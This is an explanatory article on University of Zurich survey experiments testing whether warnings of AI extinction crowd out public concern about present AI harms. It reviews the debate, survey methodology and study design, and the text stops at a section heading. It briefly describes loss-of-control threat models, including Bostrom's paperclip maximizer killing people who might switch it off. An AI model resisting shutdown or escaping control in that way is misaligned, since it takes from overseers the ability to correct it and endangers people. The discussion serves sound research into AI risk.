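# Do Warnings of AI Extinction Crowd Out Concern About AI's Present Harms? The Experimental Evidence

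## Extinction risk, immediate harms and how a survey experiment works

Since 2023, public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has focused mainly on the possibility that future AI systems escape human control and cause human extinction, and on the harm AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation, fake pornography and lost jobs. Critics of the extinction warnings argue that they draw concern and action away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this claim the distraction hypothesis. The two University of Zurich political scientists tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and found no consistent sign of a trade-off.

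### Existential risks, immediate harms and the cases in between

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such a loss, even if everybody survived.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the standard illustration, a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers give a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, killing people would serve that goal, because they might switch the system off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies are a source of raw material.

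The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the drier term "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. From evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that the systems of the time could not yet operate this way but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. The likelihood of such an outcome is disputed. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI leads to something like extinction.

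Immediate harms, also called present, current or near-term harms, are those that AI already causes or is close to causing. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Such cases are well documented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common they are. Bias is another immediate harm, for example when a system that helps make decisions about people reproduces the prejudices in its training data. Job loss is a borderline case because it is still partly a forecast. The report found no effect on overall employment so far, only some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

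Some risks are hard to classify as either immediate harms or extinction risks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. These attacks are an immediate harm, but a big enough attack on power or water supplies would be catastrophic in a way that a biased hiring tool is not. Biological weapons are also hard to classify. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That risk comes from products already on the market, and it could mean mass death that still falls well short of extinction.

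Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the division between existential risks and immediate harms. Most discussion assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends or cripples civilisation. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. If she is right, misinformation is both an immediate harm and an early stage of an existential risk, which makes it harder to say what it would mean for concern about existential risk to displace concern about immediate harms.

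Survey respondents seem to distinguish between AI's existential and immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and questions about the two kinds of risk fell into separate groups.

### How the warnings reached the public in 2023

Kasirzadeh traces the fear of intelligent machines to an 1863 text by the novelist Samuel Butler. Three events within about ten weeks in the spring of 2023 made that fear a regular news story.

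The first was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute, an AI-focused nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed that month, including Elon Musk, and the count later passed 31,000. The letter covered several risks besides extinction. Its best-known passage is a series of questions, first about machines flooding information channels with propaganda and automating away all the jobs, then about nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation.

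On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, announced that he had left Google. He wrote that he left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on his employer. The dangers he named were also of different kinds. According to the German broadcaster DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he warned of lost jobs and of fake images and text so convincing that people would no longer know what was true. He also said he had once assumed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but now thought they were much closer.

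Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories wanted the whole world to treat reducing the danger of human extinction by AI as a priority, alongside threats to society like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign.

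DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out at the time that the sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction, what to do about it and who should do it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was deliberately short because a long list of proposals would have split people who shared the general concern. The sentence also leaves out immediate harms, but in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks spoke of grappling with misinformation and malicious use while also confronting the threat to human existence. There was disagreement from the first day, and Roose's article mentions sceptics who worried more about biased and incorrect answers than about longer-term dangers.

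By the following year researchers were studying these competing stories as a subject in their own right. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues published an article on them in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. It covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. A summary from one co-author's university, the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), lists the four narratives that they distinguish:

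- The existential risk narrative: future systems could slip beyond human control, with consequences up to and including extinction.
- The effective accelerationist narrative: developers should move fast, because AI's help with global problems outweighs risks that its supporters consider minimal.
- The narrative of real, immediate societal risks: deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve priority over speculation about the long term.
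- The balanced risks narrative: governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

The Statement on AI Risk presents almost only the existential risk narrative, while the pause letter and the center's press release lean towards the balanced narrative, which covers both existential risks and immediate harms. An experiment using a message that mentions both dangers could hardly show whether concern about one reduces concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested extinction framing by itself, which presents AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or loss of human control. Participants in that group saw only headlines about existential threats.

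### A survey experiment, step by step

Suppose a pollster finds that people who read a lot about AI and extinction also worry a lot about AI and false news. We would learn very little from this about the effect of the reading, because anxious people may seek out both subjects, and people who follow technology closely will have heard of both. To isolate that effect, researchers have to assign the reading at random. In a survey experiment, they do this by showing randomly chosen groups different material before asking everyone the same questions.

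In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 2,000 adults and randomly assign 1,000 of them to read five headlines warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The other 1,000, the control group, read no headlines. Everyone then answers the question "How worried are you about AI spreading false news?" on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any difference in their answers therefore comes from either the headlines or chance.

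The treatment effect, which researchers write as β, is the estimated difference between a group that saw some material and the control group. If the control group averages 7.0 and the headline group 6.7, then β = −0.3. How large that effect is depends on the scale, and published studies use both 1 to 10 and 1 to 5. A shift of 0.3 covers about 3.3% of the distance from 1 to 10, but 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5.

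To deal with luck, researchers put a confidence interval around the estimate. If individual answers typically lie about 2 points from the average (a standard deviation of 2), the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{1000}+\frac{2^2}{1000}} \approx 0.09$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −0.48 to −0.12. If the researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

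The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the headlines had no effect. In the example it is about 0.0008. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no effect. A high p-value also does not show that the effect is zero.

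The 0.05 convention becomes unreliable when researchers ask many questions. With 20 independent questions and headlines that have no effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. Researchers therefore report adjusted p-values, which are raised to account for the number of hypotheses tested together. The crudest adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, though less strict methods exist. With 20 tests, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.20 and is no longer significant, while the 0.0008 from the example becomes 0.016 and remains significant. The adjustment matters a good deal for Hoes and Gilardi, who had 69 hypotheses across their three studies.

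To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated document with their hypotheses, questions and planned analysis before collecting data. Without this record, a team could look through 20 questions, find the one where responses changed, and claim it was the one they had set out to test.

The invented study could come out in three ways.

| Average worry about false news, control group | Average, headline group | β | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Result |
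|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 6.7 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.12 | 0.0008 | Concern falls |
| 7.0 | 6.95 | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 | 0.58 | No detectable change |
| 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.0008 | Concern rises |

Only a fall in concern about present harms would support the distraction hypothesis. A rise would suggest that fear of extinction spills over into fear of AI's other effects. The result with no detectable change needs the most careful interpretation, because its interval still includes a fall of 0.2 points, though it makes a fall of half a point unlikely. That result is also informative only if the headlines affected the participants, so the researchers would ask about extinction too. If worry about extinction did not change either, participants may have just skimmed the headlines.

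The gap between worry about extinction and worry about a present harm can shrink without anyone worrying less about the present harm. If the headlines raise worry about extinction from 4 to 5 while worry about false news stays at 7, for example, the gap shrinks from three points to two. Rating scales allow this because a participant can give every danger a 10. In a forced-choice ranking, people must pick some items over others, so one item can rise only if another falls.

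### Worry, attention and the priorities of institutions

Critics who say that extinction talk "distracts" may mean several different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The invented study measures a person's beliefs and worry, meaning how likely or serious they think a harm is and how uneasy it makes them. These can be quite stable. Someone may rate AI-made false news at 8 out of 10 in March and again in June without thinking about it in between.

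Attention is the time people spend thinking, reading and talking about an issue, and it is limited by the hours in the day. An experiment with headlines is poorly suited to detecting a loss of attention, because participants read what the researchers give them and the control group reads nothing. Nobody has to give up an article on biased software to read one on extinction, whereas readers of an ordinary news site often make that kind of choice.

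Institutions also have limited time, space and money. A parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation that funds research on loss of control cannot spend the same money on auditing hiring software. The Hertie School reports that Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and their colleagues warned that whichever narrative dominates can distort what governments take up and what researchers study, often at the expense of marginalised groups and little-publicised problems. This could happen without any change in public opinion, because legislators listen to experts, companies and one another as well as voters, and a few dozen of them could reorder an agenda. Conversely, the public could lose interest in a harm that regulators continue to police. Questionnaires therefore cannot show what happens inside institutions, and researchers have to look at bills,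 news coverage and grants instead.

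## Three positions on whether extinction warnings crowd out immediate harms

Years before the warnings of 2023, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This claim, the distraction hypothesis, became the standard reply to the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. Some people who reject it think that worry about extinction and worry about immediate harms are largely independent, while others think that each worry strengthens the other.

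### The case for crowding out

Two weeks after Geoffrey Hinton announced he had left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. In June, *Nature*'s editors published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes these passages in his reply, *Big bang, low bar*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two complaints in the editorial. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which suits technology companies and makes conflict involving AI weapons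 more likely. The second is that such talk lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender go further in their 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They see no extinction risk to weigh against these harms, because they regard rogue AI as a fantasy. In their view, language models produce fluent text without understanding it. If they are right, any time regulators spend on extinction is wasted. But that conclusion depends on their description of the technology, which is much harder to defend for today's models than it was in early 2024.

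Other critics are more specific about what the warnings displace. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argues in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts money and legislators' attention away from existing ones. AI researcher Deborah Raji says the warnings displace tractable work that people could start today. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, was also concerned with whose warnings get heard. She told Fast Company in 2023 that Hinton had not shown up when Timnit Gebru, Meg Mitchell and others took real risks, much earlier in their careers, to restrain the same corporations.

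None of this explains how the displacement would happen. The fullest account comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They concede a good deal. Extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible, they write, most people who warn of it are sincere, and some research on it should continue. What they oppose is making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their reasoning comes to this:

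1. People and institutions have finite attention, time and money. Governments pass only so many laws each year.
2. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public attention gathers on a few subjects.
3. If extinction becomes one of those subjects, some of the attention it gains will come from AI's immediate harms.
4. Measures against extinction do little about immediate harms, so nothing makes up for the loss.

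The first step is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, although copying could also draw attention to immediate harms. Somebody who starts reading about AI because people are talking about extinction may go on to read about facial recognition.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, for which Richards and colleagues offer no data. They also expect extinction warnings to draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. If all of these lose attention too, the share taken from AI's immediate harms may be small.

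Richards and colleagues give examples for the fourth step. Restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also hinder transparency and make monopolies harder to prevent. Researchers who must fill in questionnaires about extinction may neglect to ask whether their models reinforce social biases. They also name measures that address both extinction risk and known harms, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and research on detecting manipulative behaviour. They conclude that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, while prioritising known harms does not impair work on extinction. This asymmetry is the most distinctive part of their case, and an experiment can test a version of it.

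### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Many critics add that the distraction suits the companies that build AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects ways a company might gain. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which helps the company attract publicity, recruits and investors. Frightened regulators may think they need the company's advice. Executives can appear responsible by calling for rules on hypothetical future systems, while copyright and surveillance drop off the agenda. They can also welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

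Some of these gains conflict. A company that wants to escape regulation would want different laws from one that wants heavy regulation to shut out its rivals, so almost any law that passed could count as proof that extinction talk had worked.

Critics were still making this charge in 2026. In May, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In April, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, had compared the AI industry to the tobacco industry in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril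 thinks AI executives have found a new method, which is to point to bigger future harms rather than cast doubt on current ones. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023, she repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

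That sequence of events does not establish cause, because ordinary lobbying over costs and competitiveness could have produced the same result. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they noticed a story that worked and used it. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that the EU's planned rules, which dealt with matters such as privacy and copyright, might force his company out of Europe. A future threat also has the advantage that nobody can disprove it.

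A related argument is that the executives cannot mean what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply posted on fast.ai the day after the statement, argues that if industry leaders believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Buolamwini likewise suggests that companies prove their commitment by not releasing the tools they claim to fear. This is a fair test of how much the executives are willing to give up, but a weaker test of what they believe. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger is real may keep building, perhaps for a bad reason, because they expect rivals to carry on regardless.

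Industry leaders are also on both sides of the dispute. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*, reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, considers the extinction debate a distraction from real issues. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said much the same, and one of the four *Noema* writers is a vice president at Google. If extinction talk is good for business, these people either don't realize it or work for companies that gain more from reassurance. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril would agree, since he argues that AI companies do the opposite, but the history of other industries therefore gives his theory little support.

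The executives' motives don't settle whether extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. A self-interested warning may not distract anyone, and Richards and colleagues think sincere warnings are distracting people by accident.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, rebuild the critics' case as a formal argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

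- Hype and investment in AI increase.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislation at possible future developments.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would detract from addressing immediate harms. Risto Uuk, one of the seven researchers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the team has a stake in the answer.

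Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and alarmed people. They add that some of the money could pay for work on immediate harms. The timing supports their explanation, since ChatGPT came out months before the open letters, but the warnings could still have contributed to a lesser extent.

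On the dominance of executives, they reply that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement, and that rich industries have always had access to government. The first point is weak because a long list of signatories is little evidence of who gets meetings, and Hanna and Bender's example was a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which AI executives gave President Biden voluntary commitments. The second point is better, because if executives would have been at the meeting anyway, extinction warnings don't explain their presence.

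Their evidence that companies do not steer discussion towards the future is thin. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But Pichai was responding to an embarrassment, which is little evidence of what companies emphasise when they can choose the subject. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company could well discourage specific complaints while its leaders speak of danger in general terms.

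The main legislative counterexample is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a later essay in Noema, gives examples on the other side, including a British government institute whose mandate centres on extreme risks. Such cases are enough to disprove the claim that politicians attend only to the future, but not to show how much attention has moved.

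On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum, with one subject gaining only what another loses. They accept that there is some conflict. For example, someone worried about immediate harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which is a weaker claim than saying it is false.

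All four effects in this formal version concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, so a survey experiment on the public cannot refute it. Such an experiment could more easily challenge the *Noema* essay, because Richards and colleagues say that the public, as well as regulators and researchers, could be distracted.

### How much attention does an unlikely catastrophe deserve?

"Distraction" is also a value judgment, because people use the word only when they think attention has gone to something less important. Richards and colleagues defend that judgment by comparing AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational, however unlikely it is that God exists. If an outcome's importance is its badness multiplied by its probability, then an infinitely bad outcome with any probability above zero outweighs everything else.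 Richards and colleagues reply that nobody sets priorities this way. Asteroids could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on deflecting them.

Price defends a version of this reasoning that doesn't rely on infinities. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which seven people died after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price takes commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly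 one accident per 10 million flights. The 5 percent chance given by the median machine-learning researcher in the survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite is 500,000 times as high.

One could set the threshold much lower still. A one in 100,000 chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. With eight billion people at stake, a probability of about one in 114 trillion gives the same expected loss. Nobody could rule out a disaster at that level, so the principle would forbid nearly everything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts this as a reasonable objection in general but considers it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

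Those probabilities are guesses about something that has never happened, and Hanna and Bender reject the assumptions behind them. Price replies that people who want to dismiss the danger need to be very sure, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously. That seems right as a criticism of *Nature*'s editors, who dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. But it doesn't show that attention to extinction takes nothing away from other problems. Price grants that time and money are finite, and recommends that the same community work on short-term and long-term risks together.

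### Separate judgments

People who think the two concerns are independent point out that they rest on different evidence. Testing whether a hiring tool discriminates means comparing its decisions about different groups of applicants, while judging whether a future system could escape human control requires forecasting its abilities and reasoning about its goals. Someone can change their mind about either question without having reason to change it about the other. In a CNN interview that Kasirzadeh quotes, Hinton said that his worries "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, and that hers were not "existentially serious". His remark shows that someone can treat the concerns as separate without respecting them equally, and Gebru's colleagues understandably objected.

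In 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander was already attacking the idea of a trade-off in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He borrowed the economic term "substitutes", which describes goods like butter and margarine, where people who get more of one want less of the other. He wrote sarcastically that it would be odd if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two worries that worked like this. The other cases he could think of were attempts to derail an argument, such as telling opponents of abortion that they ought to worry about the health of newborns instead. He exaggerates somewhat, since some conservationists do complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. But it is fair to ask critics who claim a trade-off to explain why these two worries in particular should compete.

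Limited attention does not provide that explanation unless we also know where the attention comes from. Suppose a newspaper prints 60 articles a week, ten of them on AI's immediate harms, and now wants to run six on extinction. If the editor makes room by cutting articles at random from the whole paper, immediate harms lose one article on average. If the editor allows exactly ten articles a week on AI, immediate harms lose six. If interest in extinction leads the editor to hire a second AI reporter, immediate harms may lose none. The paper prints 60 articles in all three cases, so we can't tell from that limit alone how much coverage immediate harms will lose.

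Independence is least plausible where time or money is set aside for AI. A general newspaper can make room for extinction warnings by cutting sport, but a parliamentary committee on AI, or a foundation with a fixed AI budget, has to take the time or money from other AI issues. Independence could therefore hold for most members of the public and fail in the small, specialised bodies that decide what happens to AI.

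### Mutual reinforcement

The third position is that worries about AI extinction and about AI's present harms are complements, meaning that more concern about one leads to more concern about the other. On this view, hearing about a new danger of a technology seldom makes its other dangers look smaller and, if anything, makes them easier to believe.

A hypothetical example shows how this could be rational. A reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI companies have poor control over their systems. She thinks a given hiring tool has a 60 percent chance of being seriously biased if control is poor and a 20 percent chance if control is good, so her overall estimate of serious bias is 40 percent. Then she reads that leading scientists fear extinction. She thinks such a warning is twice as likely under poor control as under good control, so she now puts the chance of poor control at 67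 percent. Her estimate of serious bias in the hiring tool therefore rises to about 47 percent, although she has learned nothing about hiring tools.

A reader who believes the warning is marketing has no reason to raise her estimate of how likely AI is to cause harm. The warning could also reduce concern about present harms, because a rejected job application may look trivial beside the end of humanity. A reader could come to think biased software is more likely but less serious, and an experiment that asks only how "concerned" she is couldn't separate the two changes.

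The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini uses a version of the complements argument. He writes that fears of AI doom mostly take other critics' existing worries "one step further", so the two camps should join forces to persuade everyone else that things may go wrong. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* magazine, Brauner and Chan make a practical case that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues agree on that point and conclude that immediate harms should come first.

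Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is the most developed account of this causal link. It holds that ordinary harms build up until a modest shock causes collapse. She compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, since no single emission matters much, and traces how a small disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows as one failure causes another. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, instead takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event".

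She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. When people resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, which further weakens democratic institutions. Societies could probably manage any one of these problems, but not all of them together.

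Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment and assigns it no probabilities. She also says that not every social harm has existential implications. If she is right about the mechanism, work against misinformation or insecure devices also addresses existential risk, and the supposed competition for resources is much less severe.

The implications for public opinion are less clear. A causal link affects people's worries only if they know about it, and people don't learn how disinformation weakens institutions from a headline about killer superintelligence. Kasirzadeh thinks the usual discussion of existential risk neglects the accumulative route. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could use that as evidence, since it would mean that dramatic takeover stories hide the existential importance of ordinary harms.

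### What each position predicts

The three positions disagree about whether extinction headlines should raise concern about immediate harms, lower it, or leave it unchanged. A good experiment would also include headlines about immediate harms for some participants, to test whether these change concern about extinction, and questions about problems unrelated to AI.

| Position | Concern about immediate harms, after extinction headlines | Concern about extinction, after headlines on immediate harms | Concern about problems outside AI, after extinction headlines |
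|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Falls (β < 0) | Does not fall, if the *Noema* asymmetry holds | May fall |
| Independence | Stays about the same (β ≈ 0) | Stays about the same | May fall |
| Mutual reinforcement | Rises (β > 0) | Rises | No clear prediction |

Each of the two opposed predictions has a general psychological hypothesis behind it. One is the finite pool of worry, in which more fear of one threat leaves less for others, and the other is affect generalization, in which fear of one threat spreads to others.

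Testing the charge that extinction warnings serve corporate interests requires a different experiment. If the warnings protect companies, people who read them should become less willing to regulate products already on sale, or more willing to let the companies write the rules. Swoboda and colleagues expect the reverse, because they think frightening the public is risky for a company when frightened people are likely to want more regulation now.

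### Is the dispute really about the size of the risks?

Some people think the argument about distraction sidesteps the real disagreement, which is over how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Hardly anyone would complain about the attention the subject gets if everyone agreed that AI had a better than 10 percent chance of killing all of humanity within a few decades, or defend discussing it in parliament if everyone agreed that the chance was negligible. This fits how critics describe the threat, which Hanna and Bender call imaginary and Richards and colleagues compare to an asteroid strike. Bristow and colleagues likewise identify the probability of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root disagreements between the two camps. They think it contributes to disputes over how to divide resources, whether those resources are zero-sum, and whether the other side is acting in good faith.

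Agreement about the probability of extinction would probably end much of the hostility, but some disagreement would remain. Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups also differ in values. People focused on extinction tend to count everyone equally, including future generations, and to seek the greatest total benefit. People focused on immediate harms tend to give priority to those who are worst off. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could still disagree about whether the next million dollars should go to research on controlling AI or to defendants misidentified by face recognition.

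Even if people agreed about the risks, they still wouldn't know how a warning affects its audience. Before paying for a campaign about extinction, an organisation that considered extinction and biased software equally urgent would need to know whether the campaign would reduce support for its work on bias.

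## The University of Zurich experiments: design and results

In three online experiments between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Randomly assigned groups read different news headlines about AI, and everyone then rated AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

| Study | Date | Participants | Preregistered hypotheses | Statements each person rated |
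|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | 18 | One per category, drawn at random |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 3,000 (1,500 US, 1,500 UK) | 27 | One per category, drawn at random |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | 24 | All, in random order |

The two researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier study. A sample balanced on two traits can still differ from the general public on others, such as age or familiarity with technology. This affects claims about how concerned people are more than claims about what the headlines changed, because random assignment makes the groups comparable whatever the sample looks like.

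### What the four groups read

Three of the groups read five headlines each, along with the lead texts that introduce an article. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines.

The three sets of headlines roughly match three of the four narratives that *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes. That paper came out a few months after the last experiment. No group read headlines matching the fourth, balanced narrative, so the experiments don't show whether a message that mentions both kinds of risk works differently from one about extinction alone.

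Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and lead texts and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*. Using one style makes it more likely that any difference in the answers came from the subject matter rather than from the tone or politics of the original newspapers. It also makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, since the most lurid headlines probably lost some of their force. The experiments test a brief encounter with the extinction story as a sober newspaper might tell it. A frightening film, or months of worried posts from friends, could have a different effect.

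The control group read nothing, so a difference between it and the extinction group could come from reading anything about AI, not only from reading about extinction. The group that read about AI's benefits helps test this. If thinking about AI for a few minutes makes people rate it as more capable of harm, headlines about benefits such as medical breakthroughs should raise those ratings too.

### Why one question became three

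In Study 1, participants read statements about possible consequences of AI and rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue". Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability.

The wording combines two questions: whether AI could wipe out humanity and whether it will. Someone who is sure that it could, but almost as sure that it never will, might not know whether to answer 5 or 1. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi saw a related problem. The item might mix up how likely people thought an outcome was with how much it would matter. A rise in the ratings would then be hard to interpret, because the headlines might have made extinction seem more probable or just more serious.

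For Study 2 they therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Measure | What participants had to judge | Scale | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue" | 1 to 5; also 1 to 10 in Study 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Likelihood | How likely it is that each outcome "will occur within the next ten years" | 1 to 10 | 2 and 3 |
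| Impact | "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" | 1 to 10 | 2 and 3 |

Separate answers about likelihood and seriousness can show when people come to see a harm as more likely but less serious, and something like this happened in Study 2.

Hoes and Gilardi ran a third study to see whether the earlier results would hold up in a new sample, and because the first two studies had left them unsure how far participants distinguished between capability, likelihood and impact. Study 3 used only these three measures. It included capability on both scales so that they could compare the 1-to-5 version directly with Study 1.

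Study 3 also changed how many statements people rated. In the first two studies, each participant rated one randomly drawn statement about existential risk, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. Two people who agreed about everything could still give different answers if one drew a statement about lost jobs and the other drew one about biased decisions. Random drawing doesn't favour any group, but it adds noise. Study 3 removed that source of noise by having everyone rate every statement.

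The three questions measure people's beliefs about what AI can do, what will happen and how much it would matter. They don't directly measure worry. Hoes and Gilardi use "concern" to summarise these beliefs, which is reasonable because people seldom worry about things they consider impossible or trivial. But someone's fear of a danger can grow while their estimate of it stays the same.

### Nineteen outcomes

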